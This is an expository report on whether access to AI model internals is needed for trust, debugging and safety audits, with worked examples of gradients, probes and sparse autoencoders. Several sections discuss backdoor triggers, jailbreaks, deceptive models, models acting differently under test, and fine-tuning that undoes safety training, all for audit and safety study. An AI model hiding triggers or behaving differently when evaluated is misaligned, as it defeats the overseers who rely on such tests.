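# Transparency of AI Model Internals as a Precondition for Trust, Debugging and Safety Assessment

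## What lies inside a model and what it means to see it

Transparency of model internals means that people can inspect the numbers that make up an AI model and the calculations a computer performs with them, as well as the model's answers. Developers build a modern AI model by laying out a large network of simple arithmetic steps and running a training procedure that adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. The resulting model works, but nobody wrote its behaviour line by line or chose what any particular number should do. Many researchers and policymakers therefore hold that, without looking inside such a model, people should not trust it and cannot repair it or certify it as safe.

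The view that trust in a model depends on understanding it is older than today's chatbots. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found papers that presented interpretability (roughly, being understandable to people) as a prerequisite for trust, though few papers in the field defined it precisely. The word "transparent" is similarly ambiguous. People use it both for models whose files anyone can download and for models whose workings a person can follow, though a model can easily have either property without the other.

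### One unit, worked by hand

The smallest working piece of a neural network is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number and adds the results. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the numbers are 0.6 and −0.4. The sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The unit then applies a simple rule to the sum. A common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative sums with zero, so 0.8 stays 0.8. If the next step multiplies by 3, the output is 2.4. In symbols:

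$$h = \max(0,\; 0.6x_1 - 0.4x_2), \qquad y = 3h$$

The 0.6, the −0.4 and the 3 are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The 0.8 is an activation, an intermediate number that exists only while the network processes this input. With inputs of 2 and 4, the weights would be unchanged, but the sum would be −0.4 and the activation would be 0.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when something earlier in the calculation changes slightly. If the first input rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises from 2.4 to 2.58, so the gradient with respect to the first input is 0.18 / 0.1 = 1.8, which equals 3 × 0.6. For the second input it is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. The gradients therefore show which input to change, and in which direction, to increase the output. Training applies the same calculation to the weights. The gradient with respect to the first weight is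 3 × 2 = 6, and the training procedure uses such gradients to decide how to adjust each weight.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input. At inputs of 2 and 4, the unit is off and its gradient with respect to each input is zero, although a large enough change in either input would switch it on.

"Model internals" covers a model's weights and the activations and gradients that follow from them. Of these, only the weights need to be shared, because anyone who has them and knows how the units connect can compute the activations and gradients for any input.

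A large language model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Seventy billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive, but reading them at one a second would take some 2,200 years. Besides the weights, there are the activations, which the model computes anew for every token, the word or fragment of a word it handles at each step.

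### Levels of access

How much of this a person can see depends on what the model's owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends a scale of access from software testing. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, which lets a person read its weights, activations and gradients and fine-tune it (train it further on new data). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's history and use, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

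Each level permits different techniques. The grey-box column below describes one common version, in which output probabilities are the only extra.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the model on a test set | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks found by hand, by automated trial and error, or on another model and then carried over | yes | yes | yes | no |
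| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | no |
| Attacks that alter activations directly | no | no | yes | no |
| Mechanistic interpretability (tracing which internal parts produce a behaviour) | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | no |
| Copying the weights | no | no | yes | no |
| Examining training data, methods and code | no | no | no | yes |

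An "attack" here is a search for inputs, or for changes to the model's internal state, that make it misbehave. Both auditors and wrongdoers run such searches. Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box access", which lets an outsider run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights.

The last column describes a separate kind of access rather than a step up from white-box access. An auditor who has the training data and code but cannot query the model cannot run even a simple test on it. Knowing a model's history does not substitute for seeing its internals, or the reverse, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Breiman (2001) trained one small neural network 100 times on the same simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting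 weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data, and each gave a different picture of the data. Even someone who knew everything about the data and the method could not have told which of the 32 they had.

Definitions of white-box access vary, too. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code along with the weights, whereas Casper and colleagues class code and methods as outside-the-box access. Two audits labelled "white-box" may therefore have covered quite different material. The two papers also disagree on how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues call for both white-box and outside-the-box access for rigorous audits, while Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and would add more case by case.

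### Why a chain of thought counts as output

Many recent language models write out reasoning before they answer. By the definitions above, this chain of thought is output rather than a view of the model's interior. The network produces it token by token, through the same kind of calculation that produces the answer, and a person with black-box access can read it, although some developers show users only a summary. Showing the full chain of thought would reveal more output, but no weights or activations.

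Reasoning that a model writes early in its answer can change the conclusion, because the network takes each token it has written back in as input for the next. But the text does not contain the calculation itself. A large network performs billions of multiplications to produce each token, and only the token, a word or part of one, appears in the text.

Lipton draws a parallel with people, who explain their decisions in words. These explanations can be useful but seem unlikely to clarify how brains work, so he classes verbal explanation as "post-hoc" interpretation, distinct from transparency.

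A plausible account of a model can match its outputs closely while relying on different variables from the model's own computation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS scores, found that their approximation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

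ProPublica's model was an outsider's approximation, while a chain of thought comes from the model under study, but the same caution applies. Reasoning text that agrees with the answer does not necessarily describe how the network reached it. Checking that requires a separate test, such as comparing the text with the network's activations.

### Available and intelligible

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state keeps its algorithm to itself. The second is that most people cannot read code. The third, which matters most for neural networks, comes from the methods themselves and the scale at which they have to work to be useful. Publishing the algorithm removes the secrecy, and people who cannot read code can learn to or hire an expert. Neither helps much with the third source,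 because an expert with the complete file may still be unable to say why the model did what it did. Rudin draws nearly the same distinction when she writes that a black box may be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary one.

The word "transparent" covers two properties that should be separated. A model's internals are *available* to someone who can obtain and inspect them, and *intelligible* to the degree that inspecting them lets a person understand how they produce the model's outputs.

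Lipton proposes a demanding test of intelligibility called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's weights and "in *reasonable* time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the dispute spans only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the total size of a model from the amount of work needed for a single prediction. In a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, these grow at very different rates because an extra level can double the number of end points while adding only one question to any given path. Lipton concludes that no type of model is intelligible by nature, since a deep enough tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

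His second notion, decomposability, means that each part of a model has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "blood pressure over 150". He cautions that even a seemingly obvious reading of one weight may be wrong. In a simple linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

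The meaning of algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third notion, has shifted in a way that shows how easily people mistake access to a model for understanding of it. Lipton meant understanding the *learning* procedure, for instance through a proof that training will settle on a unique solution. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term for the procedure that turns an input into an output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, the 2026 wording would include any neural network with published weights, even one that nobody understands.

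Simulatability has the advantage of being measurable. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 online participants three small models to run by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network with three ReLU units in its hidden layer. For the regression and the network, participants used worksheets that set out each multiplication. They then had to predict the model's output if one input changed slightly, without redoing the whole calculation. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and 930 participants passed the attention checks.

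| Model | Ran it correctly | Predicted the effect of a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 of 930 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

In the last row, people ran the tiny network correctly more often than chance would predict, but on the changed input they did no better than guessing after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests. Following every step of the calculation did not make them understand what it does. Slack and colleagues therefore treat failure on these tasks as evidence against a model's intelligibility, but don't treat success as proof of it. The study is limited by its synthetic data, and some participants may not have understood the worksheets.

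### Four models under the same test

A lender might score applicants by adding up points for ten facts about each one, and keep the formula secret. Outsiders couldn't see the formula, but they could easily understand it if they did. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, whose documentation suggests to her that it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. For contrast, she prints a complete five-term scoring system that a learning algorithm produced for a similar task. Anyone can calculate a score with it. A 20-year-old with no prior arrests scores one point, which corresponds to a 50.0% risk of arrest within three years of release, and a 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores minus one, which corresponds to 11.9%.

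Secrecy does practical harm here because it prevents an easy check. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. Defendants cannot recalculate their scores without seeing the formula. Yet a model this simple is hard to keep secret. If the lender's formula really is a plain sum, an outsider who knows which ten facts go into it and may submit invented applicants can recover it exactly through black-box access. This takes eleven well-chosen queries, one for the starting score and one for each term.

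A published decision tree of depth four is both available and intelligible. It has at most 16 end points, and a prediction takes at most four questions. Slack and colleagues counted the elementary operations in a tree, such as looking up an input or comparing it with a threshold, and got 17 for a path of depth five and 32 for a path of depth ten. The same pattern gives 14 for depth four. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* deliberately keeps trees this shallow so that people can simulate them.

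Larger trees can still be informative to people with no technical training. Breiman describes presenting a large one, built from data on delays in criminal cases, to Colorado judges. One branch identified a district with longer delays, and as Breiman was leaving, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was slow.

A random forest grows many decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and lets them vote. The default in a standard package for the statistical language R is 500 trees, according to R Documentation's *Classification and Regression with Random Forest*. If such a forest is published, every tree is open to inspection, and each is as readable as any other tree of its depth. Yet Breiman, who developed the method, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F, and called tracing a vote among only 100 trees "a Herculean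 task". At depth four, 500 trees would need about 7,000 operations for one prediction, and the R package by default lets trees grow much deeper. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* notes more generally that when there are enough rules, a person cannot work out the decision by thought, even if each rule is simple.

I think the forest is the clearest of the four cases, because only its size makes it hard to understand.

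**An open-weight language model.** Anyone can download the weights, so everything in the white-box column of the table on access becomes possible. The training data may remain private, in which case outside-the-box access is still missing. The internals are no longer secret, but the opacity of scale remains. In a network that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, each weight enters at least one multiplication per token. At one multiplication a second, a person would need 2,200 years to simulate how the model produces a single fragment of a word. Slack and colleagues found that their participants were already failing on networks of a little over 100 operations. Decomposability doesn't help much either, since a single weight rarely has a plain-language meaning the way a branch of a decision tree does.

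Access to the internals lets researchers study both the forest and the language model with tools. Nobody reads 70 billion numbers, but a researcher can write a program that searches them, or change some of them and watch what happens. How much understanding this yields has to be tested, and it may depend on the purpose.

### Three claims

The debate is mainly about whether people need to see inside a model to trust it, debug it and assess its safety. The claim about trust is that nobody has good reason to rely on a model whose internals nobody has inspected. Lipton raised a difficulty: if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a record of accurate performance ought to be enough. The claim about debugging is that engineers who see only inputs and outputs cannot trace a failure to its cause or be confident that they have fixed it. The claim about safety assessment is that questioning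 a model, however thoroughly, cannot show that it lacks dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour.

Each of these claims can mean that access to internals is necessary, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps. If engineers with white-box access find a fault faster in an experiment than engineers without it, the result supports the claim that access helps. It doesn't show whether the engineers without access would eventually have found the fault, or whether either group would have noticed a second one.

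## The argument that safe use requires access to internals

The view that nobody should rely on a model without looking inside it rests on four premises, though the people who hold it seldom write them all down:

1. Testing a model on some inputs does not settle how it will behave on the others.
2. The model's internals carry usable information about its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.
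3. The people who assess the model can extract that information.
4. Nothing cheaper does the same work.

An implicit assumption of this argument is that safe use depends on knowing how the model will behave on inputs it has not been tested on. This assumption is easier to accept for a model that places a hospital's drug orders than for one that recommends films.

The number of premises the argument needs depends on what "precondition" means. If access is *necessary*, all four must be true. The fourth is the most vulnerable, because one easier method that worked as well would defeat the conclusion, however much the internals contained. If access only *helps*, the fourth isn't needed, since inspection only has to improve on what the same assessor would have found without it. Even all four premises don't show that access is *sufficient*, because assessors could extract something useful and still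 miss the flaw that matters. Casper and colleagues, who make a detailed case for access, call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", since audits also fail when auditors and developers have the wrong incentives.

### What testing leaves open

Take prompts of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Each position can hold any token, so the number of possible prompts is

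$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

Testing cannot cover every prompt a model might receive. People often send prompts thousands of tokens long, and a computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{27}$ tests.

The count proves less than it seems to. Most of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever send. An assessor who wants to know how *often* a model fails can also draw prompts at random from the kind people do send, and then the number of possible prompts has no effect on how many tests she needs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the formula. To have a probability of at least $1-\eta$ of seeing a failure that occurs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, she needs

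$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

random tests. For a failure on one prompt in 100,000 and a 95% chance of seeing it, that comes to about 300,000 tests. If she runs them all and nothing goes wrong, she has good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion.

This evidence has limits that matter for safety. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would still fail a thousand times a day. The evidence also covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Srivastava studies a model that behaves safely except on "trigger" inputs, which make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test prompts but a larger fraction $\delta$ of prompts in real use. If $L$ is how much worse the model does on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, then an assessor who draws $m$ random test prompts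 will misjudge the risk in real use, in the worst case, by an expected

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

or more. Suppose triggers are one test prompt in a million but one real prompt in five, and $L$ is 1. After 100,000 tests the assessor has about a 90% chance of having seen no trigger at all. The bound puts her expected error at no less than 4.5 percentage points, when the true risk could be either zero or 20%.

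In one of Srivastava's examples, engineers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. The obvious remedy is to test the car in snow, which requires no access to its software. A mismatch between tests and use is a reason to look inside only when assessors can't guess what might trigger a failure. Backdoors are the hard case, because someone has planted the trigger in the model on purpose and kept it secret.

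Srivastava's result is also much weaker against an assessor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error falls below one part in four million. To get a large gap between testing and use against such an assessor, he has to assume a cryptographic trapdoor, so that whoever triggers the bad behaviour holds a key that the testers lack.

Casper and colleagues are more concerned with practical problems. Auditors can try so few of the possible inputs that they choose "relevant" ones by rules of thumb, and these tests don't reliably find backdoors or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). People who write jailbreaks choose their prompts deliberately, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the flaw. Auditors with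 black-box access also can't study a system's parts separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that blocked its answer. A black-box audit that finds no problems can do harm by raising public trust without justification.

### What looking inside could offer

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can use gradients to work towards a failure step by step, while a black-box tester may have to keep guessing. Text makes this harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found several ways around the problem. According to Casper and colleagues, the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of using prompts. This is a harder test for the model to pass, since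 some of those alterations may be impossible to cause with any prompt.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor check for abilities that a developer has trained the model not to show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An auditor with access to a model's internals can use both gradients and fine-tuning without understanding how the network works.

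Casper and colleagues give an example of how interpretability could help an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can try many conversations and report that she saw no pandering. With white-box access, she could train a classifier on the model's activations to tell whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, that would be much stronger evidence against pandering, because the model would have nothing to base it on. But a capable language model that has just processed the words "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact, so the classifier will usually succeed, and its success doesn't show that the model panders.

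Dario Amodei, who runs the Claude developer Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately come from its opacity. Because developers don't design a model's mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and they struggle to rule it out.

Deception is his strongest example. Testers look for it by talking to the model, but they can't rely on a deceptive model's answers. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach the questioner something but is obviously unreliable. He adds that the same opacity keeps the debate about deception unresolved, because nobody can catch a model having deceitful thoughts. The case for worrying therefore rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

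On misuse, he points out that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error. Someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge it holds. He also mentions commercial drawbacks. For example, the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use opaque models to make them.

He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. No such tool existed in April 2025, but he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for it to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He reported that researchers had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized commercial model, perhaps 3% of the total given his estimate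 that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

Amodei's essay therefore supports the premise that internals hold useful information much better than the premise that assessors can already extract it. Consistent with this, he thought it did not yet make sense for governments to require such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He proposed that companies disclose their safety practices instead. He comes close to calling access necessary when he says it is "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work, but he is referring to systems more autonomous than those his company was then selling. He also says that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance improves the odds, which is a claim that interpretability helps rather than that it is necessary.

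In a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But they also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals are suitable or sufficient for those failures. One open problem they list is when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all.

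Srivastava proves a positive result for white-box assessors, but only by assuming that the assessor already has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and detects the trigger with some quality $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The number of samples the assessor needs grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so a bad probe makes the task impractical. With a good one ($\gamma = 0.8$), estimating the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples by his formula.

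Srivastava's definitions also let the white-box assessor draw samples from real use, which the black-box assessor can't do. If she could also score the model's answers to those samples, she wouldn't need the probe, because averaging about 740 scores would give the same accuracy by the standard inequality he uses in his proof. His theorems are good evidence that testing on the wrong prompts is dangerous, but they don't show that access to the model's internals would solve the problem.

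### How much an inside signal can add

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve an assessor's predictions. The assessor has a record $D$ of some queries and the model's answers, along with whatever explanation $V$ the model gave when she asked for one. She has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. The tool gives her an additional signal $W$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

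$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. It is measured here in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or 10 percentage points.

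The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the likelier of the two answers. Its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between one half and the probability it gives either answer. A signal can raise that accuracy only by changing the probability, and the gain can't exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average by how much information the signal carries about the answer.

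The limit is a ceiling, and a tool can fall well short of it. Suppose the assessor starts out thinking yes and no equally likely, and the tool moves her to 60% or 40%, each half the time. That is worth 0.020 nats, and her accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, almost exactly the most the bound allows. Now suppose she starts at 70% for yes and the tool moves her to 80% or 60%. This signal carries slightly more information, 0.024 nats, but she answers yes either way and her accuracy stays at 70%. (She might still value the signal if "yes" meant a dangerous act and she could pay for extra precautions at 80%.)

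Information counts here only if the assessor couldn't have got it by asking the model. If a model truthfully states its rule when asked, the rule is in $V$, and a tool that finds the same rule in the activations adds nothing. A researcher who compares people who use a tool with people who never thought to ask the model will credit the tool with information that a question would have revealed, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. In their experiments with planted decision rules, only the gradient-based tools reliably improved predictions when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one.

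The bound also helps clarify the word "usable" in the second premise. In one sense the internals contain everything, because the weights determine the model's response to every prompt. An assessor who has the weights can learn how the model responds to a new prompt by running it, but she can also do that with black-box access. The bound doesn't distinguish between information the internals contain and information an assessor can use, since it allows for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. The premise supports a demand for access only if the internals let an assessor learn about many untried prompts without running each one.

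An assessor who could submit every possible prompt would have the model's complete table of inputs and outputs, and no internal signal could improve her prediction of any entry. If the model chose its words partly at random, she would also have to repeat each prompt until she knew how often each answer came up. For prediction, then, internals are useful because they save queries and show where to search. Consistent with this, when the models gave no explanation, the best tool in the study by Zhong and colleagues beat black-box prediction by about ten percentage points with three sample queries but by less than five with ten queries.

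Saving queries can still make an otherwise impossible search possible. A secret trigger phrase of five tokens is one of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ candidates. If some signal in the network narrowed each position to ten tokens, 100,000 queries would cover every remaining phrase, and the assessor could confirm the trigger just by running the model.

Even a complete table of the model's inputs and outputs wouldn't show an assessor why the model gives a wrong answer or which change to the weights would correct it. It also wouldn't show how the model would behave after fine-tuning, which matters if the weights are public or might be stolen. Access to the internals can help with these questions in ways that more queries can't.

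### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to letting an auditor crash-test a car, as is done before cars go on sale. Access to the weights would be like letting the auditor inspect every component as well. They treat black-box access as the minimum because only the trained model shows how the system will behave.

Cen and Alur see advantages in limiting an audit to black-box access where possible. A black-box audit exposes little of the developer's intellectual property and creates fewer security risks. Because it doesn't depend on how the model works, the auditor needs less technical skill, and one standard procedure can cover many systems and still apply after a change of architecture. The auditor can also test situations that have not arisen yet. She can query a model thousands of times, and Cen and Alur consider the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to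 how it would behave in practice. Testing a company's human recruiters this way would take a great deal of time, and recruiters who knew about the test could change how they decided.

That last claim is too strong. It assumes that the developer gives auditors the same system as everyone else and that the model doesn't behave differently under test. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as work still to do. They concede that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions and, citing Casper and colleagues, that these audits don't always show how to fix a problem.

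Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity $g(f)$ for the model $f$, and the model complies if $g(f) \le 0$. Some requirements concern rates. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits that report how often automated hiring tools select people from different groups. An auditor can estimate each rate to within three percentage points from about a thousand randomly chosen applicants per group, however complicated the tool is. Cen and Alur doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access, because the law concerns the tool's effects on people rather than its reasoning.

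Other requirements concern the worst case. One of Cen and Alur's examples is

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta,$$

where $\ell$ is the harm done by the model's answer to input $x$ and $\eta$ is the most harm anyone will accept. A single bad answer is enough to show that the model fails. Good answers can't show that it passes unless the auditor has tried everything in $S$ or can assume something about the inputs she hasn't tried. When $S$ contains $10^{94}$ prompts, she needs the assumption, and knowledge of the model's internals is one place it might come from. Casper and colleagues mostly have requirements of this kind in mind, which explains much of their disagreement with Cen and Alur.

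Whether approval requires access to a model's internals depends partly on who carries the burden of proof, which is a decision for lawmakers. If the auditor presumes that a model complies until evidence shows otherwise, a search that finds no violations leaves the model approved, and the developer has no reason to provide access to its internals. If she presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer has to persuade her. A developer who can't do that with test results has a reason to offer more, possibly including access to the weights.

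Attacks on language models give another reason to doubt the fourth premise. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on leading closed models came from work on open-source models. Researchers used gradients to find a damaging prompt for an open model, then tried it on the closed one. These attacks show that gradients are useful, but also that an auditor can sometimes benefit from them without access to the model she is auditing. Interpretability is also only one of several safeguards that Srivastava says could make up for the limits of testing, along with constraints on the system's design, guarantees from training, and monitoring after release.

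*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It says that outside evaluators *may* need grey-box or white-box access to answer high-stakes questions. It also says that this access is highly limited at present and will matter more as auditors reach the limits of black-box methods.

### What evidence would bear on each premise

Failures that emerge in use after extensive testing would support the first premise only if someone checks that better-chosen tests would not have caught them. A failure triggered by a secret phrase that testers had no reason to try is much better evidence of the limits of testing than a failure in snow, which shows that the test set included too little snow.

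To test whether a model's internals carry usable information, researchers can train it to misbehave on a known trigger, record its activations only on ordinary prompts, and check whether those activations predict its behavior when the trigger appears. They need to compare these predictions with those of an assessor without access to the activations who has the same query record and has asked the model to explain itself. Otherwise, an apparent advantage from internals could be due to inadequate questioning of the model.

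Assessors' ability to extract information from a model's internals depends partly on their skills and tools. The obvious way to test this is to give two groups of investigators the same amount of time to find an undisclosed flaw in a model, with only one group able to see the internals. The test should include some models with no planted flaw, because a method that finds deception in every model is useless to an auditor.

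Testing the claim that no cheaper method would suffice requires giving black-box testers as much money as another team spends on access and interpretability. If the black-box testers find the same flaws, access was not necessary for finding them. If they keep missing flaws that the other team finds, access is necessary only given present methods, because someone may still invent a cheaper one.

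## How the internals are read

Today's language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and nearly all the tools for examining a model's internals work on this list. Every layer takes the list as input and adds to it. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token's identity. As the layers run, a step called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the network multiplies the list by a fixed set of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token that could come next.

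Researchers try to read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and produces a list of 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions, and most methods search for directions in that space that correspond to something a person can name.

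Some methods give only correlational evidence that a pattern in the activations accompanies some property of the text or the answer. Others give causal evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. All of them require white-box access, either directly or through someone who has it and will run them on request.

| Method | What it requires | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
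| Probe | Activations, with examples labelled in advance | A score for one property | Correlational |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients | A score for each input token or internal part | Causal, for small changes |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations from a large body of text | A short list of active features | Correlational |
| Circuit tracing | Activations, gradients and trained features | A diagram of how features affect one answer | Causal estimate for one prompt |
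| Logit lens | Activations and the unembedding matrix | A ranked list of tokens | Correlational |
| Jacobian lens | The same, plus gradients to set it up | A ranked list of tokens | Built from average causal effects, but each reading needs its own check |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a second language model trained to read them | An answer to a question | Correlational |
| Natural-language autoencoder (NLA) | Activations and two further language models | A few short paragraphs | Correlational |
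| Steering and activation patching | Permission to change activations during a run | A change in the model's behaviour | Causal |

### A probe, worked by hand

To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects activations from cases where she already knows whether the model was being honest. She then finds a direction that separates the two groups. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The honest examples are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the deceptive ones are (0, 2) and (2, 4). The honest average is (2, 0) and the deceptive average is (1, 3). The simplest probe uses the difference between them:

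$$w = (1,3) - (2,0) = (-1,3).$$

To score an activation, she multiplies its first number by −1 and its second by 3, and adds the results. The honest examples score −1 and −3, and the deceptive ones score 6 and 10. The midpoint between the two averages, (1.5, 1.5), scores 3, so she sets the threshold at 3. A new activation of (1, 2) scores −1 + 6 = 5, so the probe flags it.

This result shows only that the new activation is closer to the deceptive average than to the honest one, not that the model lied. If the deceptive examples were all about money and the honest ones about the weather, the researcher may have built a probe that detects the topic of money. Four examples are also very few. Even with a hundred, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if she labels the examples by coin toss. Accuracy therefore means little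 unless she measures it on examples that weren't used to build the probe.

Even an accurate probe may detect something the model doesn't use. Suppose the later layers use only the first number in each activation, while the probe relies mainly on the second. The probe could classify every new case correctly even though the quantity it measures has no effect on the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe probes as correlational for this reason.

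### Gradient attribution

Gradients give a first estimate of what the model uses. The single unit from the start of this report had inputs of 2 and 1, an output of 2.4, and gradients of 1.8 and −1.2. One common form of attribution multiplies each input by its gradient, which credits the first input with 3.6 and the second with −1.2, adding up to the output of 2.4.

Each credit predicts how the output would change without that input, and the prediction can be wrong. If the first input fell from 2 to 0, the unit would switch off and the output would fall from 2.4 to 0, but the input's credit predicts a drop of 3.6, to −1.2.

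Researchers accept such errors because the method takes little compute. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient of a chosen output with respect to every activation, whereas testing each activation individually would take a separate run.

### Features and circuits

A researcher has to decide what a probe should detect before she builds it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents far more concepts than it has numbers per token by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few of them at a time. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation $h$ as

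$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0,$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction of length one in a large learned dictionary, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of active features. (Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.)

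For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first plus four of the second reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly, at a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third also reconstruct it exactly, but at a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the description with one feature. If the network produces (3, 4) whenever the text mentions a bridge, the third direction becomes a bridge feature.

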